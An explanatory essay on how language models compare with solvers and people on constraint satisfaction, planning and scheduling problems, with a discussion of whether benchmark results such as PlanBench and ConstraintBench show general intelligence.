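# Language models on problems with many constraints: how they compare with people, and whether the skill shows general intelligence

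## What a many-constraint problem is and what is claimed about language models

Constraint satisfaction is the task of choosing values for a set of variables so that every condition on a list holds at once. Timetables, duty rosters, seating plans and Sudoku grids all have this form. Researchers have written software for such problems since the early 1960s, and the best of it now routinely handles cases far too large for a person. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were applied to these problems much later and at first did badly. Some people now think that a language model given enough relevant information is better than a person at finding solutions that meet many requirements at once, and a few conclude that such systems are already generally intelligent or even superintelligent.

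### Three meetings and two rooms

*Constraint Programming* (Rossi, van Beek and Walsh, 2006) defines a constraint satisfaction problem as a set of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and a set of relations that restrict which values may occur together. Its example is scheduling university exams, where the variables are the time and place of each exam. The constraints are that no room may hold more students than it has seats and that two exams with a student in common may not overlap.

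In a smaller case, an office has to schedule a budget meeting, a design meeting and a hiring meeting. It has a large room and a small room, both free at nine and at ten. Each meeting can take four values (two rooms at two hours), so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible timetables. There are three constraints: two meetings cannot share a room at the same hour, the design meeting needs the large room, and the budget and hiring meetings cannot run at the same hour because one manager has to attend both. Eight of the 64 timetables meet all three.

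Any of the eight is a feasible solution. If the large room costs more to hire, the optimal solutions are the four that use it only for the design meeting. Finding an optimal solution is usually more work than finding a feasible one. It is also harder to check, because a feasible timetable only has to be tested against each constraint, while proving a timetable optimal means ruling out every cheaper one. Showing that a problem has no solution means ruling out every possible timetable. A short program can therefore confirm that a language model's schedule breaks no rule, but judging how far the schedule falls short of the best possible one takes a solver's proof or a known bound.

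Constraint satisfaction problems are in general NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer can be checked quickly, but no known method finds answers quickly in every case. ("Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Any problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be translated into any NP-complete problem, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

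Cook and Mitchell (1997), in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*, point out that NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If no fast general method exists, this means only that every algorithm takes an infeasible time on infinitely many inputs, and many of the inputs found in practice are easy. NP-completeness alone is therefore weak evidence that a given puzzle is a serious test for a person or a machine.

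### Why more constraints can make a problem harder or easier

If the design lead must also attend the budget meeting, the number of feasible timetables falls from eight to four, but the puzzle becomes easier to solve by hand. If the design meeting is at nine, the budget meeting must be at ten, so the hiring meeting must be at nine, in the small room because the design meeting has the large one. Only the budget meeting's room is left to choose. If the design and hiring meetings conflict as well, it is also easy to see that no timetable works, because three meetings that can't overlap need three different hours.

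Researchers study the effect at scale using random 3-SAT, in which every variable is either yes or no. Each constraint, called a clause, gives a value for each of three variables, and at least one of the three must have the value given. An example is "the first is yes, or the fifth is no, or the ninth is yes". Of the eight possible settings of the three variables, only one breaks the clause. The constraint density is the number of clauses per variable.

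With 20 variables there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible assignments. Each random clause leaves seven eighths of them on average. After 40 clauses about 5,000 assignments remain, after 85 about twelve, and after 104 about one. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, gives the general formula, which for clauses of three variables reads

expected number of solutions = 2^n × (7/8)^m

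for n variables and m clauses. For large n this quantity switches from growing to shrinking at 5.19 clauses per variable. Above that density a large random formula almost certainly has no solution.

Solutions usually disappear sooner than the average suggests. A random formula with 1,000 variables and 4.5 clauses per variable has about 10^40 solutions on average, but nearly every such formula has none, because a very small minority with enormous numbers of solutions accounts for the whole average. The change from nearly always solvable to nearly never solvable happens at about 4.27 clauses per variable. Statistical physicists predicted that value more than twenty years ago, but it still lacks a full proof. Gamarnik recounts that in 2026 first Carenini and then an internal OpenAI model proved that a fixed threshold exists for every clause length from three upwards. Achlioptas and Vorobyev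 (2026) proved in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* that the threshold for 3-SAT is at most 4.26678. The best proven lower bound is only 3.52, according to Vorobyev (2026) in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*.

The hardest large instances lie close to this threshold. Cook and Mitchell describe tests of a standard search program on formulas with 50 variables. The program solved most formulas with fewer than about three clauses per variable very quickly, and needed only moderately more effort for those with more than about six. In between, the effort rose steeply and peaked where about half the formulas had a solution. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) shows the same curve for a more modern solver on formulas with 75 variables, with the peak near 4.26 clauses per variable.

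In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor gave the explanation that most later work has followed. When a problem has few constraints, there are many solutions, and almost any sensible sequence of choices reaches one. When it has very many, a wrong path leads to a contradiction within a few steps, so the search can abandon it early. Near the boundary, there are many near-solutions that differ widely from one another. A program can fill in almost the whole assignment before a conflict appears, and then it may have to go back nearly to the beginning. Solutions near the boundary are also hard to reach from one another. *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026) describes a connected space of solutions that breaks into exponentially many small clusters as the density approaches the threshold, after which the clusters vanish.

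The search can drop a wrong path early through constraint propagation, which means working out what each choice implies for the variables still open. Rossi and colleagues illustrate it with two variables x and y that may each be 0, 1 or 2, under the constraint x + y = 1. Neither variable can be 2, so a solver rules that value out before trying anything. In 3-SAT, once two of the three demands in a clause have failed, the third must hold. That fixes another variable, which may settle further clauses. The more clauses each variable appears in, the longer these chains of implications become and the fewer guesses remain. The second version of the meetings puzzle was easier for the same reason, since one guess settled almost everything.

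A problem's difficulty depends on its size as well as its density. Cook and Mitchell cite measurements by Crawford and Auton, whose search program needed effort that grew with the number of variables, n, roughly as 2^(n/19.5) near the threshold and as 2^(n/68) at higher densities. At those rates, going from a trivial problem to one with 400 variables multiplies the work by about 1.5 million near the threshold and by about 60 well above it. With 20 variables, the factors are about 2 and 1.2, so there is hardly any peak in difficulty at the threshold. A puzzle small enough to print in a magazine can therefore be easy even at exactly the critical density.

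### Language models and reasoning models

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. According to a Quanta Magazine article on the limits of language models, they learn the syntax of written language and much of the knowledge in it during training. A model answers a question by producing one word or piece of a word at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. This procedure has no built-in step for search. If an early choice in a timetable is wrong, it stays in the text and the model continues from it.

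In 2023 the common view was that language models were bad at constraint problems for about this reason. In a remark that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted on his blog, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard said he thought nearly everyone agreed that the language models of the day were not a path to superintelligence, and he named planning as what they lacked. He gave the examples of fairly simple stacking and graph-colouring problems, which require trying things and backtracking, and said that "unless it's something pretty similar in its training, they just fail terribly." The task in graph colouring is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with a given number of colours so that no two linked points match. Scheduling the three meetings that cannot share an hour is an example, with hours in place of colours, and Cheeseman and colleagues note that many practical timetabling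 problems can take this form.

The main change since Howard's verdict is the reasoning model. Further training, usually by rewarding correct final answers, leads this kind of language model to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In the chain, the model can write down a partial assignment, find a conflict, and return to an earlier choice, which is a form of backtracking. Constraint problems suit this training unusually well because a program can check the answers.

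*Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025) tested six models, including two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, on networks of four to eight points with two to four colours. The largest case has 4^8 = 65,536 colourings, which a computer can try in an instant. A test of that size can show whether a model searches systematically at all, but it gives little idea of how the model would do on a large instance near a threshold.

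What a success shows also depends on which part of the work the model does. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier studies into three groups: those in which the model translates an ordinary description into a formal statement of variables and constraints, those in which it finds the solution itself, and those that combine it with conventional solver software. When a model writes the formal statement and a solver does the search, success is evidence of skill at translation. The joint result can still be impressive. TU Wien's *How AI Helps Solve Problems It Doesn’t Even Understand* reports that language models read the code of a constraint problem and proposed extra rules that narrowed the search, which the solver still carried out. It also reports that for one problem the combination found better solutions than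 any known before.

### The claim in three parts, and the evidence each would need

The claim is that language models beat people at problems with many constraints when the models have a great deal of relevant data, and that this amounts to general intelligence or superintelligence. Most of the disagreement probably comes from those who accept the comparison with people but reject the conclusion about intelligence.

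To show that models beat people, researchers need a human baseline. People of known skill have to attempt the same problems under stated limits of time and tools, and a program or a competent judge has to check both sets of answers by the same rules. The problems should be new, because the model may otherwise succeed by having seen something similar in training, as Howard suspected. They should also be hard, and the number of constraints is a poor measure of difficulty. Cook and Mitchell mention formulas with thousands of variables and tens of thousands of clauses that a simple program solves with two or three backtracks each, and complain that most published experiments of the time had used densities in the easy region. This kind of difficulty affects people too. *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* reports an experiment in which each participant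 solved 64 3-SAT problems, or 72 problems about whether a short enough route connects a set of cities, or 72 about packing valuable items within a weight limit. The same general measures of complexity affected performance in a similar way on all three. A comparison between people and models is therefore hard to interpret without a statement of how difficult the problems were.

Testing the part of the claim about data requires an experiment that varies the amount of information while keeping the underlying problem the same, and that gives people the same material with enough time to read it. Otherwise a model's advantage might come mostly from reading speed or background knowledge rather than from fitting requirements together. When a true answer exists, as with a cipher or a patient's illness, each additional piece of relevant evidence is also another constraint that can rule out wrong answers.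 Past a certain point, this makes the problem easier for anyone who can take the evidence in. Better results with more data would therefore not be enough to support the claim, and the model's lead over people would have to widen as the data grow.

The conclusion about intelligence requires much more. General intelligence means ability across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and superintelligence usually means ability well above that of the best humans in practically all cognitive domains. The section on superintelligence discusses an essay by the economist Noah Smith on whether present systems are superintelligent. High scores on constraint problems could support such a conclusion if the skill transferred to other kinds of tasks, or if the same system did comparably well on those tasks without such transfer.

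3-SAT is NP-complete, and *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) gives as one reason for testing models on it that many reasoning problems, including planning, reduce to it. The history of solvers suggests that a system can master 3-SAT without mastering those other problems. WalkSAT, a simple program from the 1990s, can do nothing except look for solutions to such formulas, yet it solved ones that no person could solve by hand. It starts from a random assignment and repeatedly changes one variable in an unsatisfied clause. On formulas with 2,000 variables and 8,480 clauses, almost exactly at the threshold, it solved about half, taking about an hour each on average. Cook and Mitchell reckoned that those were most of the ones that had a solution.

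A defender of the claim can reply that someone has to give WalkSAT the clauses, whereas a language model can work out the constraints from an ordinary description. I think this is the better argument, and it shifts the question from searching for a solution to formulating the problem. Rossi and colleagues stress that it is difficult to find a good formal model of a real problem, and that in many real problems no solution can meet every constraint, so someone has to decide which constraints are only preferences.

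## Planning: finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal

A planning task consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of possible actions. A plan, or solution, is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Researchers usually write these tasks in a formal language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). One PDDL file gives the rules of a domain, such as what trucks can do. Another gives the particular task, such as which trucks and packages exist, where they are and where they must end up. Solvers for these tasks are called planners.

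### Preconditions as constraints

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) illustrates the format with a truck that delivers a package from Paris to London. Suppose the truck and package both start in Paris and there are three actions. Loading requires the package and truck to be in the same city and moves the package into the truck. Driving requires a road from the truck's current city to the next. Unloading requires the package to be in the truck and leaves it in the city where the truck is.

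The three actions can come in six orders, and only load, drive, unload works. Four others fail because an action's precondition does not hold, for example because the truck has left for London before anyone loads the package. The remaining order (load, unload, drive) violates no precondition but leaves the package in Paris.

Planning is a constraint satisfaction problem whose variables are the action at each step and the facts that hold after it. Each action has preconditions that depend on the earlier steps, so a wrong move at step 40 of a 500-step plan can make step 400 impossible. Some mistakes only add steps, as when a truck has to go back for a package it left behind, but others are permanent. In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there.

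Unlike the three meetings in the timetable puzzle, a plan has no fixed number of steps, which makes planning harder in the worst case than any NP-complete problem. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) note in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* that even deciding whether a PDDL task has a plan is EXPSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input. But many test domains are far easier than this. In Blocksworld, the best known of them, a hand moves one block at a time to turn one set of towers into another. Putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up always works. A Blocksworld test that accepts any valid plan therefore mostly measures whether a system can follow a simple procedure for many steps without a mistake. Sokoban has no such procedure,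 so a system has to search for a plan.

### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam (2022) proposed formal planning tests because most claims about language models' planning rested on everyday tasks, where it is hard to tell planning from recall. The most widely used part has 600 Blocksworld tasks, with three to five blocks and plans of two to 16 steps. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) ran OpenAI's models on these tasks with one worked example each. GPT-3 solved six of the 600 tasks and GPT-4 solved 206, or 34%.

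Valmeekam and colleagues then renamed the actions and facts in the tasks. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "on the table" becomes "planet". Another version uses random strings of letters and digits. The change makes no difference to a planner, which works only with the structure of the task. Drew McDermott had introduced the same trick to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners did not depend on particular domains. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 tasks with the original names, one in Mystery Blocksworld and none with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes probably came from pattern matching, since reasoning should still work when the names change.

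*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay on whether language models can reason in general, treated the blocks results as some of the best evidence that they cannot. But it also objected that phrases such as one object "feasting" another are unnatural English, and that the random-string version would be nearly incomprehensible to people too. If people also failed the disguised tasks, a model's failure on them would not show that it was matching patterns rather than reasoning.

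Valmeekam and colleagues did not run that experiment, but they did give the ordinary version to people, which most later planning studies have not done. Fifty participants each received one random task from the test set, with the same description of the rules that the models had. Thirty-nine (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although participants had not been asked for the shortest plan. An earlier version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* describes the procedure more fully. Participants practised on an example, wrote a plan in their own words, rebuilt it from a list of permitted actions, and earned a bonus if it was valid. In a separate group of 23 people, 17 (74%) succeeded.

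With 50 people, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the human figure is rough, but GPT-4's 34% was clearly below it. In September 2024, o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored above the human figure. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave it the same 600 tasks within a week of its release. It solved 97.8% of them, along with 52.8% of the Mystery Blocksworld tasks and 37.3% of a new version with random strings.

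The model's 97.8% against people's 78% is the closest this line of research comes to a direct win over people, but the win is narrow. The tasks had at most five blocks to move, so the participants who failed had probably misread a rule or made a slip, rather than faced more constraints than they could handle. On 110 larger tasks, with six to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved only 24%, and no people attempted those. The researchers also made 100 of the small tasks impossible. The model recognised 27 of them as impossible and gave a complete but useless plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 solvable tasks in about a quarter of a second each, whatever names were used. The model took 40 seconds on an ordinary task and cost about $42 per hundred tasks.

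Some recent models solve nearly all of PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without a planner, scored 97% on Mystery Blocksworld and between 97% and 99% on three other PlanBench sets, one of them also disguised. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored only 33% on Mystery Blocksworld and 7% on the disguised logistics set. When GPT-5.4 instead wrote the PDDL files and a planner did the search, the combination scored 100% on both.

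The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same four sets, so GPT-5.4's unaided scores may reflect how the researchers ran or graded it more than its ability. GPT-5-mini also graded each answer by comparing it with a reference plan, and repeated gradings of the same GPT-5.4 answers on these sets differed by 6 to 10 points. That variation is too small to explain the gap between the two models, but a program that checks each plan step by step would have removed the doubt about grading.

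Models still differ in how well they handle long plans. In *SokoBench*, Monti et al. (2026) simplified Sokoban so that a puzzle's difficulty depended mostly on the length of its solution, and found that reasoning models did steadily worse beyond 25 moves. On the longest of these puzzles, La Malfa and colleagues measured scores of 76% for Gemini 3 Flash and 34% for GPT-5.

### Frontier models against competition planners

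Corrêa and colleagues ran the most demanding comparison so far. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. A validation program, VAL, checked every plan. Each planner had 30 minutes per task on one processor core.

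Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, which had won the competition's track for finding plans of good quality, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as the 204 solved by LAMA, a planner researchers often use as a baseline. The older GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain, along with results for obfuscated versions, in which random strings replaced every name.

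| Domain | What the plan must do | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange towers of blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
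| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu overall, but that lead depends on two domains. It solved 36 more tasks in Childsnack and Spanner and 25 fewer across the other six, so a different choice of domains could have put the planner ahead. Using the best of the study's three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks. It is fairer to call the result rough parity than a win for Gemini, though even parity is remarkable for a system that wasn't built as a planner. Newer models are already in use, so language models can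 probably solve at least this many tasks now.

Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do best on tasks where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, for example, the agent can pick up every spanner it passes on the way to the gate and then use them one after another. Anyone who sees this pattern can solve a task of any size, while a general planner may have to explore a huge number of combinations.

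The losses seem to have two causes, the length of the plans and the need to think ahead. Miconic can also be solved by a simple method, since the lift can fetch and deliver passengers one at a time, and all three planners solved all 45 tasks. But with up to 470 passengers, a plan can run to well over 1,000 steps, so Gemini's nine failures there probably come from length, though GPT-5 did produce one valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps. In Sokoban, a system has to foresee which pushes will trap a box, and both models solved only a third of the tasks. Rovers probably combines the two difficulties, with as many as 29 vehicles and plans of up to about 1,200 steps.

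Other tests also suggest that a model can write valid plans without all the abilities that search requires. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) tested component skills, such as listing every action possible in a given state, and nearly all the models scored below 65%. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied small open models and found signs of two separate planning abilities, only one of which improved with model size.

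Corrêa and colleagues compared models only with software, so their results do not show that language models plan better than people do. A person who knows the Blocksworld recipe could apply it to 477 blocks, given enough time, but would have to write out more than 1,000 steps without an error. A human baseline on tasks like that would mostly measure patience and care. If participants could use a computer, it would make sense for them to run a planner. Medium-sized Sokoban puzzles would allow a better comparison between people and models, because they require search and their solutions are short enough for a person to write down.

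The planners also need far fewer computing resources. They typically solve a task within seconds on one core with 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 of the tasks, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory to run. A planner never returns an invalid plan, but a language model's plan is only safe to use after a program such as VAL has checked it.

### What obfuscation tests

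When random strings replaced the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 245 solved tasks to 231, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to 0. Familiar words still help, but the best model now solves only 6% fewer tasks without them, whereas GPT-4 lost nearly all its solved tasks three years earlier. Gemini also wrote much longer chains of reasoning for the obfuscated tasks, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words).

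Obfuscation changes the names in a domain but not its structure, which a solver that has seen the domain before can recognise. For example, a grid on which an agent pushes objects is recognisable as Sokoban whatever the objects are called. Corrêa and colleagues examined Gemini's reasoning and found that the model consistently identified four of the obfuscated domains: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. In those four, it could have used strategies from its training data.

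The model never identified the domains Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. If it had succeeded mainly by recognising domains, it should have done much worse on these four. But it lost only seven tasks there in total, the same as its net loss in the four domains it did recognise. Recalling a named domain therefore cannot explain much of the result. The model may still have seen problems of similar form under other names, since sorting, fetching and delivering are common in textbooks and program code, and renaming cannot rule that out.

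### Shortest plans and reusable programs

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however wasteful. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the recipe of putting every block on the table first, even where it could have left part of a tower standing. A shortest plan is much harder to find, and they write that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage there. (The next section takes up optimisation without a solver.)

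*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a Google DeepMind study by Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), seems to contradict this. In its Blocksworld tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had to pull one block out of each of many towers and stack these goal blocks in a given order. The model found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks. LAMA failed or produced longer plans on tasks with about 25 or more goal blocks, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the tasks. However, the planners had only 60 seconds per task, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes.

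The tasks also had an unusually simple structure. Because no two goal blocks shared a tower, each could be dug out separately, and the length of the shortest plan follows from a formula:

shortest plan = 2 × (total number of blocks lying on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

In one task, seven blocks are stacked on one goal block and three on the other. Moving each of these ten blocks to the table takes two actions, and stacking one goal block on the other takes two more, for a total of 22. This plan can be found without search. The model's reasoning is consistent with not searching, since its length grew linearly with the length of the plan, at about 47 tokens per step. With search, it would normally grow much faster.

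When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, which made the order of moves within a tower matter, the model still solved about 58% of the tasks. But the share it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%, and its plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Even the 21% for the simpler tasks is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the model follows the theoretical optimum with near-perfect precision.

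Bohnet and colleagues also answered part of the complaint about unreadable disguises by rewriting the tasks as puzzles about detaching and attaching the nodes of a graph, with rules in clear technical English. Gemini still found shortest plans, but it began to fail at around 90 goal blocks, earlier than in the version with blocks.

If models are better at finding a method than at carrying it out over hundreds of steps, it makes sense to have them write the method as a program. Pereira and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for one program per domain, a function that estimates each state's distance from the goal. A simple procedure then repeatedly moves to a neighbouring state with a lower estimate, and it reaches the goal unless it gets stuck in a state with no such neighbour. A checker looks for these states in a set of small training tasks. When it finds one, the model receives the state and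 the estimates for the states around it, and writes a new function.

The model needed an average of 3.4 attempts for a whole domain. Eight of the ten domains never took more than five, while Floortile averaged eight and Sokoban nine. The resulting functions almost never got stuck on 900 test tasks, most of them much larger than the training tasks. Every plan is valid because the procedure can only take actions whose preconditions hold.

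## Scheduling, routing and allocation, with and without solver software

Companies and public bodies already use solvers to draw up rosters, delivery routes and production plans. A language model can write the answer itself or translate the problem for a solver. The studies in this section compare models with solvers, published records or one another. None includes a human baseline, so they provide only indirect evidence for or against the claim that models beat people.

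### Answering without a solver

In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) gave six models 200 business problems, 20 in each of ten domains. Each prompt described a firm in ordinary language, listed its constraints and asked for the cheapest, fastest or most profitable plan. The models had one attempt at each problem and no tools. A program then checked every constraint, recalculated the plan's value and compared it with the value that Gurobi, a commercial solver, had proved optimal. A plan counted as optimal if it met every constraint and came within 0.1% of Gurobi's value.

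GPT-5.2-pro did best, producing feasible plans for 65.0% of the tasks and optimal plans for 30.5%. The other five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro) produced feasible plans for 44.5% to 64.0% and optimal plans for 8.5% to 21.5%. The researchers discarded any problem whose optimum the solver, Gurobi, could not prove within the time limit, so Gurobi would score 100% and the test cannot show a model beating it.

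| Domain | What the plan decides | Feasible, average of six models | Feasible, best model | Optimal, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | Which depots to open and whom they serve | 85.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Production mix | How much of each product to make | 83.3% | 95% | 56.7% |
| Order fulfilment | Which source supplies each order | 79.2% | 90% | 10.8% |
| Job-shop scheduling | When each machine does each operation | 76.7% | 95% | 34.2% |
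| Shift scheduling | Who works which shift | 70.8% | 85% | 42.5% |
| Portfolio | How much to invest in each asset | 66.7% | 70% | 10.0% |
| Vehicle routing | Which vehicle visits whom, in what order | 41.7% | 80% | 0% |
| Bin packing | Which item goes in which bin | 26.7% | 70% | 14.2% |
| Project planning | When each task starts and finishes | 8.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Crew assignment | How many hours each worker spends on each task | 0.8% | 5% | 0% |

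In facility location, opening cheap depots and assigning each customer to a nearby one usually gives a feasible plan. The cheapest plan is harder to find, because opening another depot adds a fixed cost but may save on every delivery. The models' feasible plans typically cost 9.4% more than the optimum, and even the best of the 102 cost 0.8% more.

Oddly, none of the 102 feasible plans was optimal. The test may partly explain this. The sample prompt requires exactly one depot to serve each customer, but the formula that Tso and colleagues print for this domain lets several depots share a customer's demand. Sharing can cost less when depots are nearly full, so a plan that followed the prompt might not have been able to match the solver's cost.

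Only one of 120 attempts at crew assignment produced a feasible plan. Each task needs a certain number of hours from qualified workers, and the workloads have to stay balanced. Suppose wiring needs ten hours and painting eight. Ana can only wire, Cy can only paint, Ben can do both, and no one may work more than an hour longer than anyone else. One solution gives Ana six hours of wiring, Ben four of wiring and two of painting, and Cy six of painting. If the wiring turns out to need 13 hours, all four numbers have to change. Ana and Ben can't take on the three extra hours alone without unbalancing the workloads, so Cy must take over some of Ben's painting. A model that fixes one broken constraint at a time will keep breaking others.

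The models' worst domain is one of the easier ones for a solver. Tso and colleagues describe the hours as continuous quantities and the constraints as linear, which makes the problem a linear program, a type for which fast general methods exist. It is probably hard for a model because the model has to adjust many linked numbers together, to exact totals, while writing text.

Some other failures had little to do with search. In project planning, nearly all the violations were tasks the model made too short. It may have misunderstood how to count durations, since a task that runs from period 3 to period 5 lasts two periods or three, depending on whether both ends count. In bin packing, the most common error was naming a bin that did not exist. GPT-5.2-pro also misstated the value of its plan on 22 of the 200 tasks, typically by about 14%, so it would be risky to let the model judge when its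 plan is good enough.

A model that answers directly has to both read the problem and search for a solution. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) points out that this makes it difficult to tell whether an infeasible schedule comes from a misread constraint or a failed search. The low scores in project planning seem to come from misread constraints, and crew assignment may involve both kinds of error.

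### What happens as constraints accumulate

*R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) raises the number of constraints step by step. Each problem asks for any feasible schedule of a project's tasks. There are 200 levels with ten problems each, and every level adds one rule of the form "this task must finish before that one starts". With only such rules, the problem is easy at any size, because one can keep choosing a task whose predecessors are all done. A second set adds periods when a resource is unavailable, earliest starts and deadlines, and pairs of tasks that may not overlap. A third applies the same types of constraint to moving server racks between two data centres.

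The researchers tested nine models without tools and counted a model as failing at the first level where it solved fewer than seven of the ten problems. With ordering rules alone, GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 never failed. On the second set, GPT-5 and o3 passed all 200 levels, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at level 50 and Grok 4 at level 40. On the data-centre problems, GPT-5 failed at level 95, Grok 4 at 61, Gemini at 50 and o3 at 49. GPT-4o failed at the first level of both harder sets.

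Jain and Wetter conclude that the interaction of different kinds of constraints is the main bottleneck. That fits most of the models but not the two best, which did about as well on the mixed constraints as on ordering alone. The sample problems suggest why. The mixed sample has 12 tasks and rules out overlap for more than two thirds of the possible pairs, which leaves little to decide. Running the tasks one at a time in a suitable order, with a few pauses, meets every constraint and finishes at time 58. The data-centre sample has only two racks and ten tasks, but both racks need the one forklift. Unracking the first as soon as it is ready makes the second miss its deadline at minute 52, so the second has to go first. If the other problems resemble these samples, o3's lower score on the data-centre set had more to do with the need to look ahead than with the number of constraints.

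All the models in these two tests now have successors. The most recent comparable test is *SCHEDBench*, by Sharma and Sharma (2026), which put 1,132 problems from well-known scheduling collections into words and gave them to 13 models, again without tools. GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 55.9% of them, and the next best, Gemini 3 Flash, for 29.5%. GPT-5.4 managed only 3.7%. Sharma and Sharma generally used each model's default settings, so part of the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 may come from how much each model reasons by default. GPT-5.5's results by type of problem are a useful check on the idea that many constraints make a problem hard:

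| Type of problem | Average number of constraints | Problems | GPT-5.5 feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse rostering (NSPLib collection) | 30 | 80 | 91% |
| Nurse rostering (competition problems) | 107 | 69 | 64% |
| University timetabling | 157 | 21 | 5% |
| Project scheduling, one way to do each task | 322 | 400 | 22% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 696 | 262 | 98% |
| Project scheduling, several ways to do each task | 740 | 300 | 57% |

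Job-shop problems have nearly 700 constraints on average but no deadlines, so doing one operation at a time always gives a feasible schedule. The difficulty is making the schedule short. University timetabling has fewer than a quarter as many constraints, but all the lectures have to share a limited number of rooms and hours, and GPT-5.5 found a feasible timetable in one of 21 cases.

A model can also get a low feasibility score while meeting nearly every constraint. If it met each constraint with a probability of 99.5%, and its errors were independent, it would meet all 322 constraints of a typical single-mode project (one way to do each task) only about 20% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.5's 22%. Real errors are not independent, so the calculation is only an illustration. Sharma and Sharma also rewrote the same problems in different ways and found that reordering the constraints alone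 changed how many of them the models broke.

For electricity grids, by contrast, Bernier and colleagues report the share of individual constraints met. The models had to set each generator's output and the voltage at each connection point to meet demand at low cost. Open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters satisfied about 55% to 60% of the constraints on grids with 14, 30 and 118 connection points, and reasoning models did no better than others. Nearly all the satisfied constraints were simple limits, such as a generator's maximum output. Before further training, the equations that require power flows to balance held at 12% of the connection points at best, and in many cases at fewer than 3%.

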